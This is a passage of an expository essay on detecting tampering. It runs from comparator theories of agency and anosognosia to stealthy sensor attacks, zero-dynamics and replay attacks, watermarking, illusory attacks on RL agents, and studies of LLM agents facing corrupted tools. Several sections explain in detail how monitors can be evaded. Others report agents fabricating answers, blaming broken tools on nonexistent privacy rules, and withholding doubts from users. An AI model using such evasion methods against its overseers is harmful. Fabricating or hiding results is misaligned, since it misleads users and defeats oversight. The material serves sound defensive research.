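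Frith also applied his theory to *thought insertion*, the belief that someone else has put thoughts into one's mind. Critics objected that comparing a predicted thought with an actual one makes little sense, because predicting a thought already involves thinking it. Lukitsch accepts this objection to the older theory but proposes a different comparison, in which the sense of agency comes from reducing prediction errors over time rather than from a single successful match. Someone who stumbles on rocky ground and keeps adjusting their steps to recover may therefore feel more agency than a bus passenger who correctly predicts every turn. The proposal explains why a match is not enough, but it is a theoretical argument rather than an experimental test.

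### Failures without an alarm

A stroke can paralyse one side of the body and leave the patient convinced that it still moves, a condition called *anosognosia for hemiplegia*. On the comparator account, the patient still intends to move the arm and predicts the movement, but the brain does not register that the arm has stayed still. A large mismatch therefore goes undetected, which is the reverse of what happens in a delusion of control.

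In 2008, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues tested four paralysed patients who denied their paralysis and four who didn't. The patients saw a lifelike rubber hand in the position of their paralysed left hand. The experimenters told them to raise the hand, told them that someone else would raise it, or gave them no reason to expect a movement. When the rubber hand stayed still, the patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to claim that it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. The instructions made no such difference to the other patients.

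The comparison between instructions is the strongest part of this study, because poor eyesight, general confusion or neglect of the left side should have affected all three conditions. Expecting movement wasn't enough to produce the claim, since patients made it less often when they expected someone else to raise the hand. Their intention to move seems to have outweighed what they saw. The study had only four patients, but another experiment supports the idea that such patients still plan real movements. In 2012, Francesca Garbarini and her colleagues asked patients to draw lines with the healthy hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed one. The lines became more oval in patients who denied their paralysis, as they do when healthy people draw with both hands.

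These results make it unlikely that patients deny their paralysis just because they never try to move, but they don't show why patients don't notice the mismatch. Many paralysed patients can intend to move an arm and see at once that it hasn't moved, so denial must involve another fault, either in the comparison or in how the patient uses its result. Researchers haven't agreed on where this fault lies. In 2005, Anna Berti and her colleagues linked the denial to damage in premotor areas, while Hans-Otto Karnath and his colleagues linked it to damage in the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex.

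## Which kinds of tampering can no such monitor detect?

Some tampering leaves no mismatch, or one no larger than ordinary noise, so it is harder to detect than the large mismatch missed by patients who deny their paralysis. In the folder example, someone could delete one extra file and add another in its place. The agent would expect seven files and count seven. A better forward model or a stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the swap doesn't change the count.

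Engineers have studied this problem mainly in power grids, water networks and factories, where an attacker might falsify sensor readings. Their statistical results apply to any monitor, biological or artificial, that bases its alarms on what it observes.

### The most that any detector can achieve

A monitor has to choose between two hypotheses. Its observations come from a probability distribution P if nobody has interfered, and from a different distribution, Q, if someone has.

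The usual test in control engineering needs only P. The monitor divides each mismatch, or residual, by the typical size of the noise, squares the result, and adds up the squares over some period. It raises an alarm if the total is larger than noise would plausibly produce. Engineers call this a chi-squared test, after the distribution the total follows when there is only noise.

A monitor that also knows Q can use the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observations under Q divided by their probability under P. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, raising an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold catches at least as much tampering as any other test with the same false alarm rate. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a tamperer adds 0.1 to every reading. A mismatch of 2 is then only exp(0.1 × 2 − 0.1²/2) ≈ 1.2 times as probable with tampering as without it, so it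 is very weak evidence of tampering.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average strength of this evidence when there really is tampering:

D(Q‖P) = average of ln(Q/P) over tampered observations

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero only if they are identical, and it adds up over independent observations. With natural logarithms, a constant bias of δ standard deviations contributes δ²/2 nats per observation, so a bias of 0.1 standard deviations contributes 0.005.

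The divergence limits every possible detector. If a monitor flags a share *a* of clean cases and a share *b* of tampered ones, then

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ D(Q‖P)

This holds because the monitor computes its alarm from the observations, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. If the divergence is zero, *b* equals *a*, so the monitor flags tampered cases as often as clean ones. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) calls such an attack *strictly stealthy*. The false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks then add up to at least 1. A monitor that flags 1 percent of cases at random does just as well, since it misses 99 percent of attacks.

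A weaker standard of stealth lets the best detector do slightly better than guessing. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) calls an attack *ε-stealthy* if no detector can improve on a random guess by more than ε. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) explains that measuring stealth by the divergence lets engineers estimate how much damage a stealthy attacker could do without first choosing a detector.

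### A small bias and a long wait

How long would a monitor need to detect the bias of 0.1? The best test for a known constant bias averages the mismatches. Suppose that the monitor may flag 0.1 percent of clean cases and should catch 90 percent of tampered ones. On a bell curve, these two requirements correspond to 3.09 and 1.28 standard deviations, so the number of independent observations it needs is

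n = ((3.09 + 1.28)/0.1)² ≈ 1,900

A single observation is almost useless for detecting the bias, because a monitor that checked each reading separately at the same false alarm rate would flag 0.14 percent of biased readings and 0.10 percent of clean ones. Averaging over 300 observations, the number of tool calls in the earlier example, would raise the detection rate only to about 9 percent. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so 20 are enough for a bias of one standard deviation.

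For the same task, with *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.9, the left side of the inequality is 5.89 nats, so any detector needs at least 5.89/0.005, or about 1,180, observations. This lower limit is correct but not exact, since the best test needs about 1,900. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly warns that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth when the monitor has only a short stretch of data.

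With enough data, though, the monitor will find any constant bias. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) relies on the Chernoff-Stein lemma, by which the divergence governs the probability of detection as the number of observations grows. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* points out that a definition of stealth is too weak if it limits only the divergence per observation, because the total keeps growing. With the bias of 0.1, the total is 5 nats after 1,000 observations and 50 after 10,000. An attacker has to keep this total small to stay hidden indefinitely.

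The monitor also has to use the right test. After 1,900 observations, the averaging test catches 90 percent of these attacks, but the chi-squared test catches only about 0.3 percent at the same false alarm rate. The chi-squared test squares each mismatch, which removes the sign that distinguishes a steady push from ordinary noise. If the designer doesn't know what kind of tampering to expect, the monitor can therefore do far worse than the theoretical limit.

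Checking the order of the mismatches, or residuals, as well as their sizes helps because an attacker might get the sizes right and still leave a pattern in the sequence. In a well-modelled linear system without interference, the residuals are independent of one another and follow a bell curve of known width. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) shows that an attacker in such a system becomes easier to detect if the altered residuals are correlated over time or if their distribution departs from that curve.

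### A baseline that follows the drift

The calculation so far assumes that the monitor's expectation stays fixed, but most real monitors have to keep learning because sensors age and surroundings change. Suppose the monitor uses the learning rule from the invented electric fish example, but moves its baseline by a share r of each mismatch instead of by half. If a tamperer adds a constant bias, the baseline gradually shifts to include it. At r = 0.05, half of the bias has disappeared from the mismatch after 14 observations, far fewer than the 1,900 that the monitor needs.

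Now suppose that the tamperer shifts the readings by a further d at every step. Leaving noise aside, each mismatch depends on the one before:

next mismatch = (1 − r) × mismatch + d

The mismatch grows until the baseline moves as fast as the readings. At that point the next mismatch equals the current one, which gives

mismatch = d/r

With r = 0.05 and a drift of 0.005 standard deviations per step, the mismatch settles at 0.1. After 2,000 steps the readings have moved by 10 standard deviations, but the mismatch is still 0.1. This is why an adaptive monitor can fail to detect gradual change. Similarly, people in the earlier experiments were less aware of a large rotation when it had grown in small steps.

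Slower learning makes the drift easier to detect. At r = 0.01, the same drift would leave a mismatch of 0.5. But the monitor would take five times as long to adjust to harmless changes, and would raise more false alarms while it did.

Unlike an attack with zero divergence, a slow drift is detectable in principle. The monitor misses it only because its baseline drifts along with the readings. If the monitor also kept an old copy of the baseline, it would easily detect the shift of 10 standard deviations. Comparing against the old copy wouldn't identify the cause, though, so if the sensor normally drifts that much as it ages, the tampering may still look like ordinary operation.

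### Illusory attacks

A tamperer can do much more damage by replacing the observations with false ones that are consistent with each other. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Earlier attacks on such agents changed each observation by a limited amount without keeping successive observations consistent. In CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart appeared to jump sideways. Any monitor that could predict the cart's motion could detect this.

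A *perfect illusory attack* shows the agent something other than the true state, but every sequence of observations and actions has the same probability as it would without the attack, so the divergence between the attacked and unattacked distributions is zero. An *ε-illusory attack* allows a small divergence, up to ε, which lets it do more harm or work in more settings.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that lasts one step. It starts in one state, call it A, with a probability of 1/3 and in another, B, with a probability of 2/3. The agent sees the state and should choose the matching action. Rewards of 2 for a correct choice in A, ½ for a correct choice in B and nothing for a wrong choice reproduce the averages that they give:

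| | Share of runs in which the agent sees A | Share in which it sees B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Attacker always shows the wrong state | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Without an attack, the average is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × ½ = 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces it to zero, but also makes A appear twice as often as it should. This attack has a divergence of 0.23 nats per run, so a monitor with the same error rates as before would need at least 26 runs to detect it.

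The illusory attacker shows B whenever the true state is A, and shows A in half of the runs where the true state is B. The agent then sees A in 1/3 of runs and B in 2/3, just as it would without an attack. It chooses correctly only when the attacker shows B truthfully, which happens in 1/3 of runs, so its average reward is 1/3 × ½ = 1/6. The attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage but cannot be detected from the observations.

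This depends on the agent not seeing its reward while in use, which Franzmeyer and colleagues state as an assumption. An agent that could see its reward would soon notice that it averaged 1/6 instead of 1. They call an observation channel that the attacker can't alter *reality feedback*, and suggest that it may be decisive for safety.

Perfect illusory attacks also don't exist in every environment. They require some real uncertainty, because if a task always starts in the same state and every action has one certain result, any false observation would differ from the expected one. In the simulated tasks, the starting position was uncertain. The attacker showed the agent a consistent run of the same system from a different but equally likely start, in which the agent's actions had their normal effects.

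### Testing the attacks on a learned monitor and on people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a detector that had learned from clean runs how observations normally follow from actions. It accumulated evidence over each run, with a threshold chosen to flag about 3 percent of clean runs. The four test environments were CartPole, a pendulum that the agent had to keep upright, and two simulated running robots. The table gives the percentage of runs that the detector flagged. The earlier attack and the ε-illusory attack had the same limit on the size of each change, and the earlier attack learned to do as much harm as possible within that limit.

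| Task | Clean | Earlier attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| CartPole | 3.2 | 100 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 3.1 | 100 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Hopper (robot) | 2.8 | 95.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The detector caught nearly every earlier attack but flagged illusory ones about as often as clean runs, or less often. Avoiding detection barely weakened the attack in CartPole, where the agent's reward fell from 500 to 11 under the ε-illusory attack and to 9 under the earlier one. It weakened the attack more in Hopper, where the perfect illusory attack reduced the reward only from 958 to 679, while the earlier attack pushed it below zero.

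In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1 percent of clean runs but none of the runs under the ε-illusory attack. The attack's observations may have fitted the detector's predictions better than real ones do. If so, a monitor that also flagged unusually good fits might have caught some of these attacks. Such a monitor wouldn't catch a perfect illusory attack, which also reproduces the normal amount of misfit.

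The ε-illusory attacks had another weakness because their training penalised observations that did not follow properly from the one before, but not unusual patterns across many steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that a monitor needs to test whether each step fits the model and whether the sequence contains long-range correlations that a clean one would not. In principle, the second test could detect attacks that pass the first.

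In practice, both attacker and defender struggle to estimate distributions over long sequences. The error of a standard method shrinks with the number of samples N only as N^(−4/(4 + k)), where k is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension but 38 times as much in 17, the largest number in these tasks. Jain (2024), in *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the exact calculation of detectability from one time step to two, and learned an attack that was both harmful and hard to detect. Even adding the second step was difficult, because what counts as normal at each step depends on everything that happened before it.

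Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students what the normal Pendulum and CartPole systems looked like, then asked whether each of several short videos showed the same system. The students said no for 34 percent of the clean videos, 81 percent of those with the earlier learned attack, and 32 percent of those with an ε-illusory attack.

This is good evidence that people can tell crude attacks from consistent ones, but weaker evidence that they can't detect illusory attacks. A modest ability to detect them probably wouldn't show up in results from ten people who rejected a third of the clean videos. The CartPole videos also lasted only ten frames, and participants only watched, so they had no commands of their own from which to predict the next frame.

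### Tampering that matches a normal state

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out exactly when an attack is undetectable in a linear system, where the effects of separate inputs add up. They assumed a worst-case attacker who knows the whole system and its true state at all times and has unlimited computing power.

Under their basic condition, an attack is undetectable if the system, left alone, would produce the same observations from some normal starting state. The swapped file meets this condition because an untouched folder could also have held seven files. The tampering a monitor can rule out therefore depends on how much information it has about normal operation.

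A *static* monitor checks only whether measurements taken at the same moment agree. For example, two sensors in the same tank should show the same water level. Such a monitor can't detect any attack on the process itself, because if someone drains the tank, both sensors correctly show the lower level. A *dynamic* monitor also has a model of how the system should change over time, so it can detect that the level fell while every valve was closed.

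For a dynamic monitor, Pasqualetti and colleagues describe the system by a hidden state x, an attack u and measurements y:

rate of change of x = A x + B u

y = C x + D u

The matrices A and C describe the system, and B and D describe where the attacker can interfere. Undetectable attacks exist exactly when some attack and some starting state keep y at zero forever while x is not zero. Adding that attack and starting state to normal operation changes the state without changing any measurement. Engineers call this motion the *zero dynamics* of the system.

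A small example in discrete steps shows how bad this can be. Suppose that a machine has a hidden quantity h and a measured quantity m, and that a disturbance *a* affects both:

next h = h − a/2

next m = m + h + a

If the disturbance always equals −h, it cancels the effect of h on the measurement but makes h grow by half at each step:

| Step | Hidden quantity h | Disturbance a | Measurement m |
|---|---|---|---|
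| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.38 | −3.38 | 0 |

After ten steps h is about 58, and the measurement is still zero. An undisturbed machine with h = 0 would also show zero forever, so the measurement can't distinguish the two cases. A second sensor for h would reveal the problem at once. A monitor given the starting value h = 1 would also detect it, because it would predict m = 1 at the next step but measure 0. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) describes attacks of this type as undetectable for monitors that have no information about the starting state.

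Locating an attack is harder than detecting it. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that attacks at k points can be impossible to locate whenever an undetectable attack exists at 2k points or fewer. If two attacks at different places produce the same measurements, their difference is an attack on up to 2k points that doesn't change the measurements. To be sure of locating any tampering at a single point, a designer has to rule out undetectable tampering at every pair of points.

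These theorems concern linear systems with known equations, and they assume an attacker with knowledge that few real attackers have. But the basic condition for an attack to be undetectable, that some normal state would produce the same observations, doesn't depend on linearity. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and that noise gives attackers more ways to avoid detection.

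### Replaying normal data

An attacker who doesn't know the equations can still use a *replay attack*, which means recording the sensors during normal operation and playing the recording back while interfering with the machine. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite two examples, the Stuxnet attack on an industrial control system and the use of old footage to fool surveillance cameras. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) lists replay among the attacks that standard residual detectors miss, along with attacks on the zero dynamics and *covert attacks*, in which the attacker subtracts the effects of the interference from the measurements.

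A monitor with a copy of its own commands can still miss a replay of old observations, because the commands can repeat too. Suppose a controller chooses each command from the current measurement by a fixed rule. When it receives yesterday's measurement, it issues yesterday's command, and the recording then shows the result that command had yesterday, which matches the monitor's prediction.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed recordings. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to each command. The real machine responds to the current signal, so a recording of its earlier responses won't match. Engineers call this method *dynamic watermarking*.

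*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives a compact version of the test. If z is the measurement that the controller receives, u is its ordinary command and e is the secret signal, then the residual is

r(t + 1) = z(t + 1) − A z(t) − B (u(t) + e(t))

In normal operation, everything cancels except the noise w. During a replay with a delay of τ steps, the ordinary commands still cancel because they repeat, but the random signals do not:

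r(t + 1) = B (e(t − τ) − e(t)) + w

The residual now correlates with the current secret signal, and the monitor can test for this. Without that signal, the residual would be only w, and the replay would look completely normal.

A secret file name would serve the same purpose in a folder. Before asking for a listing, an agent could create an empty file with a random name, which an old listing can't contain.

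### What a random probe costs

The probe disturbs the system it protects. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* describes the choice of probe as maximising the probability of detection within a limit on the loss of control performance. For a simple example of how steep this trade-off is, suppose B = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor may again flag 0.1 percent of clean cases and should catch 90 percent of replays. The observation counts below are lower limits from the inequality, so a real detector would need more.

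| Standard deviation of the probe | Increase in the variance of the controlled quantity | Evidence per observation | Observations needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 nats | Never enough |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.005 nats | 1,173 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.14 nats | 43 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.65 nats | 10 |

A probe that hardly affects the machine takes about as long to reveal a replay as a monitor takes to detect the bias of 0.1. Detecting a replay within a few dozen observations requires a probe that makes the machine run noticeably rougher.

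One way to reduce the drawbacks of probing is to probe harder only when there is reason to. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the strength of the probe in machine-tool controllers based on operating conditions and the detector's confidence. Earlier designs used a fixed strength.

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the method to nonlinear systems. In a linear system, engineers can calculate exactly how much a probe improves detection and how much it worsens performance. The paper instead evaluates both effects using *incremental gains*, which describe how strongly a system's output responds to a change in its input. Engineers add the probe to the existing control signal, so they don't have to redesign the controller or the detector.

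Nobody can write down an equation that predicts every pixel of a camera image, so *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) uses a learned model instead. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the model predicts how these numbers should change after a command that includes the secret probe. If the images come from a recording, the expected response is missing. An AI agent with a learned world model could do something similar. However, errors in the learned model can hide the response to a weak probe or imitate a response that is missing.

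### When the probe fails

The remedy works against replay because a recording removes the machine's response to the probe, but an attacker who leaves that response in place can still escape detection. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in a linear system, a secret probe does not change whether undetectable attacks exist, and that an attacker can design such an attack without knowing the probe. In the example with the hidden quantity h, a probe would change the measurement in the same way with or without the disturbance, because their effects add. The monitor would receive the correct response to its probe while h kept growing.

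Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not the worst case, which seems right. Probing is still useful because it blocks replay, which takes far less knowledge than designing the zero-dynamics attacks that probing can't block.

The probe also has to stay secret until the real result arrives. The illusory attacks in the simulated tasks would pass this test even if the agent added something random to its action, because the attacker saw each action and calculated the next false observation from it. Likewise, a tamperer who can read an agent's commands can copy the random file name into a false listing. More random actions wouldn't help, because the agent would need a channel that the tamperer can't read or can't rewrite.

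## Do language-model agents notice wrong results when they have stated no prediction?

Most language-model agents have no monitor that predicts every observation well. They may still notice a wrong result, because their knowledge of the task gives them a rough idea of what to expect. To measure how often they do, researchers have deliberately given agents faulty tools, mostly with failures that imitate accidents.

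### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and the output of a calculator that was sometimes wrong. They point out that someone multiplying 120 by 131 expects a result around 10,000 that ends in zero, and so can reject an obvious error without knowing the exact answer.

The models often copied the false output, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped some of them a lot. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent, but GPT-4's only from 86 to 89. When Sun and colleagues asked the models whether to accept or reject each output, GPT-4 was right 92 percent of the time without any warning. The larger models rejected most false answers even to problems they couldn't solve. They evidently had information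 about the right answer that they didn't always use. Similarly, people detected more swapped photographs after an interviewer had helped them recall their choice.

### Explicit and silent faults

Agents working on a long task aren't usually asked about each result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Three of the four kinds of fault were explicit, meaning the agent received an error message. The fourth was silent, meaning the call succeeded but returned a false result, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off or a list with an item missing. Only the returned value was wrong, and later calls worked normally.

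| Fault | What the agent received | Share of trials in which it treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | The correct result | 26.8% |
| Timeout | An error message | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error message | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | An error message | 91.2% |
| Silent corruption | A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |

Agents noticed the three explicit faults 91.3 percent of the time overall. They noticed each about equally often, although the faults required different responses, such as trying again or finding another tool. To notice the silent fault, an agent had to compare the result with something else it knew, such as a fuel tank's capacity when the result reported more fuel than the tank could hold.

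In 226 of the 1,920 trials, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Kraishan excluded these and used another language model to judge the rest. The judge was given one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with Kraishan on 86 percent of the 92 trials that Kraishan had also coded by hand. An agent that noticed something odd but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, so the figures measure what agents report. Reports can leave out errors that affect behavior, as when typists slowed down after errors that they didn't report.

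The 26.8 percent comes from 306 trials without a fault, where the judge assessed a successful call from the middle of the run. It changes the meaning of the other figures, because agents would have treated some of the corrupted results as problems even if they had been correct. If such unfounded doubts are equally common in both cases, the share of corruptions that agents noticed because of the corruption is

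(58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) = 44 percent

The same correction reduces the rate for explicit faults only to 88 percent. As yes-or-no detectors of silent faults, the agents would have an AUC of about 0.66, counting ties as half. They would raise about 80 false alarms in 300 correct tool calls. If one result in a hundred were corrupted, about 98 percent of their alarms would be false.

These calculations are rough. The corruption usually came early in the run, while the clean results came from the middle. Agents may also have had good reasons to see a problem in some correct results, and some corruptions may have been impossible to notice. A share price 30 percent too high is still a possible price, so the agent would need a second source to find the error.

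Silent corruption had little effect on the final state of the agents' environment. Corrupted runs ended in the same state as a clean run in 60 percent of trials, close to the 63 percent rate at which two clean runs matched each other. But when an agent only reads a wrong value, it can leave the files and accounts correct and still give the user a false report.

### Newer models and a stricter test

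In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, on online shopping tasks. They gave every model the same record of earlier steps, in which one value was correct, silently wrong or replaced by an explicit failure, and then let the model continue freely.

The models noticed between 21 and 34 percent of the silent errors, and Opus 4.8 noticed the most. Zhang and colleagues required an agent both to identify the anomaly and to act on it, so these rates don't show that newer models are worse than Kraishan's. By the same standard, the models noticed only 47 to 59 percent of explicit failures. The models completed 72 to 83 percent of tasks when the value was correct, 51 to 56 percent after an explicit failure, and 28 to 40 percent after a silent error.

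In one case, a user had read an article about stocks, but the record had been altered to categorize it as "Pet/Cat". GLM-5.2 then checked the user's video history, which contained nothing about finance or pets. It took the lack of finance videos as support for an interest in pets and recommended cat food and litter. The model had used the false category as its expectation when judging later evidence.

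Agents that noticed an error didn't always fix it. Among runs in which the agent noticed, 66 percent succeeded if it called the original tool again and 39 percent if it didn't. Repeated calls never returned the false value, but some agents got the right data and then replaced it with their own guess.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, all newer than the models that Kraishan or Zhang and colleagues tested. They may well notice more wrong results, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight models of different sizes. With each tenfold increase in size, the share of tasks completed without faults rose by 18 percentage points, while the rate of recovery from faults rose by only 5.

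### When agents give a false answer

An agent that can't get the data it needs should say so. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents give a false answer instead. They ran Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. These are five of the nine faults:

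| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "fabrication", although the agent calculated correctly from incomplete data and invented nothing.

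One experiment tested whether the returned content caused false answers by changing only that content and keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35 percent of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20 percent when it returned an empty result and 16 percent when it returned a refusal. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs.

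Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper difference between explicit and silent failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and gave it a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or attributed the failure to a nonexistent rule or limitation. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45 percent were when it reported success with the value blacked out.

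Truncated data caused dishonest answers only 3.5 percent of the time in tests by Sethi and colleagues, although partial data was the worst fault for Kaynar and colleagues. Sethi and colleagues cut the output off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. Half a sales table still has a total, and the total doesn't show that rows are missing.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports fabrication in 56.6 percent of valid responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models after empty or damaged results. But its definition of fabrication includes answers such as "there is no profile data available", which is a reasonable reading of an empty list. More surprisingly, when a prompt told the models to prioritise privacy and security, false claims that a policy prevented the request rose from 0.25 to 3.95 percent. In those cases, a user would hear about a privacy rule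 when the actual problem was a broken tool.

### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan tested six models, a pair from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had one reasoning model, which reasons at length before it acts, and one model without this step. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9 percentage points less often than the other models, but changed their next action 10 points more often and recovered about as often. The gap in treating faults as problems was 17 points for Qwen, 6 for Claude and 4 for DeepSeek, and only Qwen's was clear.

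Kaynar and colleagues got an apparently opposite result, with false answers rising from 17 to 26 percent when they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning. But they compared each model with itself, while Kraishan compared models with different training, and they counted false final answers rather than remarks about a problem. A reasoning model might settle a doubt while deliberating and never mention it. Kraishan would count that silence as a miss, even though settling the doubt could prevent a false answer. Written reasoning therefore probably helps a given model avoid false answers, but a reasoning model won't necessarily report more faults than its non-reasoning counterpart.

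Even when agents doubt a result, they don't always tell the user. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a tool's output in their reasoning and then passed it on without a warning.

### Does it help to ask for checks?

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent to check its results. Experiments with such instructions disagree:

| Study | Instruction | Outcome, before → after |
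|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong; verify its output | GPT-3.5's correct answers: 46% → 81% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail; here are ways to recover | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success after a temporary silent fault: 7% → 43% |
| Kraishan | After each call, check whether the result is what you expected | Silent faults noticed by two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants: 61% → 60% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data; never make up a value | False answers: 17% → 14% overall, 38% → 40% with partial data |
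| Sethi and colleagues | State whether retrieval was OK or FAILED, then answer | Dishonest answers: 14.1% → 0.9% |

Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may lose its force when the agent has to notice an anomaly in the middle of a task, whereas the calculator experiment presented one output at a time. The agents' ordinary prompt also already mentioned that tools might behave unexpectedly, so the extra line added little. And it asked them to compare each result with an expectation that they had never written down. (The next section covers agents that predict first.)

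Zhu and colleagues gave their agents more specific actions to take, such as retrying or switching tools. Retrying fixes a temporary fault even if the agent hasn't noticed it, so some of the improvement may not reflect better detection. But retrying can't explain all of the improvement, because Gemini's success also rose from 9 to 34 percent when the tool kept returning false data. The effect varied by model, and MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve at all on temporary silent faults.

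Sethi and colleagues' instruction worked best, perhaps because it gave the model an acceptable alternative to answering. Telling the model only to verify the output left 6.5 percent of answers dishonest. But every tool result in their test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. Zhu and colleagues likewise used their warning only in runs with a fault. By contrast, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reports that verification prompts made agents adopt less false content and largely preserved their accuracy when the tools were right.

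Zhang and colleagues gave three models a separate step for checking each result before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but success rose only modestly, and not at all for Opus 4.8.

### Can a second model catch what the agent misses?

Kaynar and colleagues also added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent after an error appeared. A program then checked whether the figures in the final answer were in the tools' outputs or followed from them. Correct answers rose from 46 to 56 percent, and false ones fell from 17 to 11 percent.

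With partial data, false answers fell only from 38 to 32 percent. There was usually no error message to activate the supervisor, and a total calculated from half a table follows from what the tool returned. Checking an answer against the tool's output can show that the agent made something up, but not that the output is false.

Automatic checks on outputs have a similar weakness. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that its detector caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values, such as fields with a known format, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. The detector flagged 0.8 percent of about 53,000 recorded responses from public tools, so it would raise far fewer alarms than Kraishan's agents did.

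### From accidents to tampering

An agent sees the same text whether a faulty database or an attacker changed a number. If it misses an accidental change, it would presumably miss the same change made on purpose. These experiments therefore show that simple tampering can succeed.

These experiments are less informative about how well agents would detect an attacker who can choose what to change. Zhang and colleagues' models detected 34 percent of altered numbers, but only 10 percent of categories that had become too broad or too narrow. An attacker who knew this would alter categories. Most agents in these experiments could recover by calling the tool again, but an attacker could return the same false value each time. Detection and recovery rates would probably be lower under careful tampering.

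Error messages can be false too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes tools that report an error or a timeout after the action has taken effect. An agent that tries again without checking may pay a bill twice. Agents respond to nearly all explicit errors, so an attacker could use a false one to make them repeat an action.

Some experiments use deliberate attacks. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) reports that GPT-based agents in three frameworks completed 92 to 99 percent of tasks with clean tools and 59 to 67 percent with poisoned ones. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes a program that alters tool results before they reach the agent (the "returned observation" entry point from the first section). The paper tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

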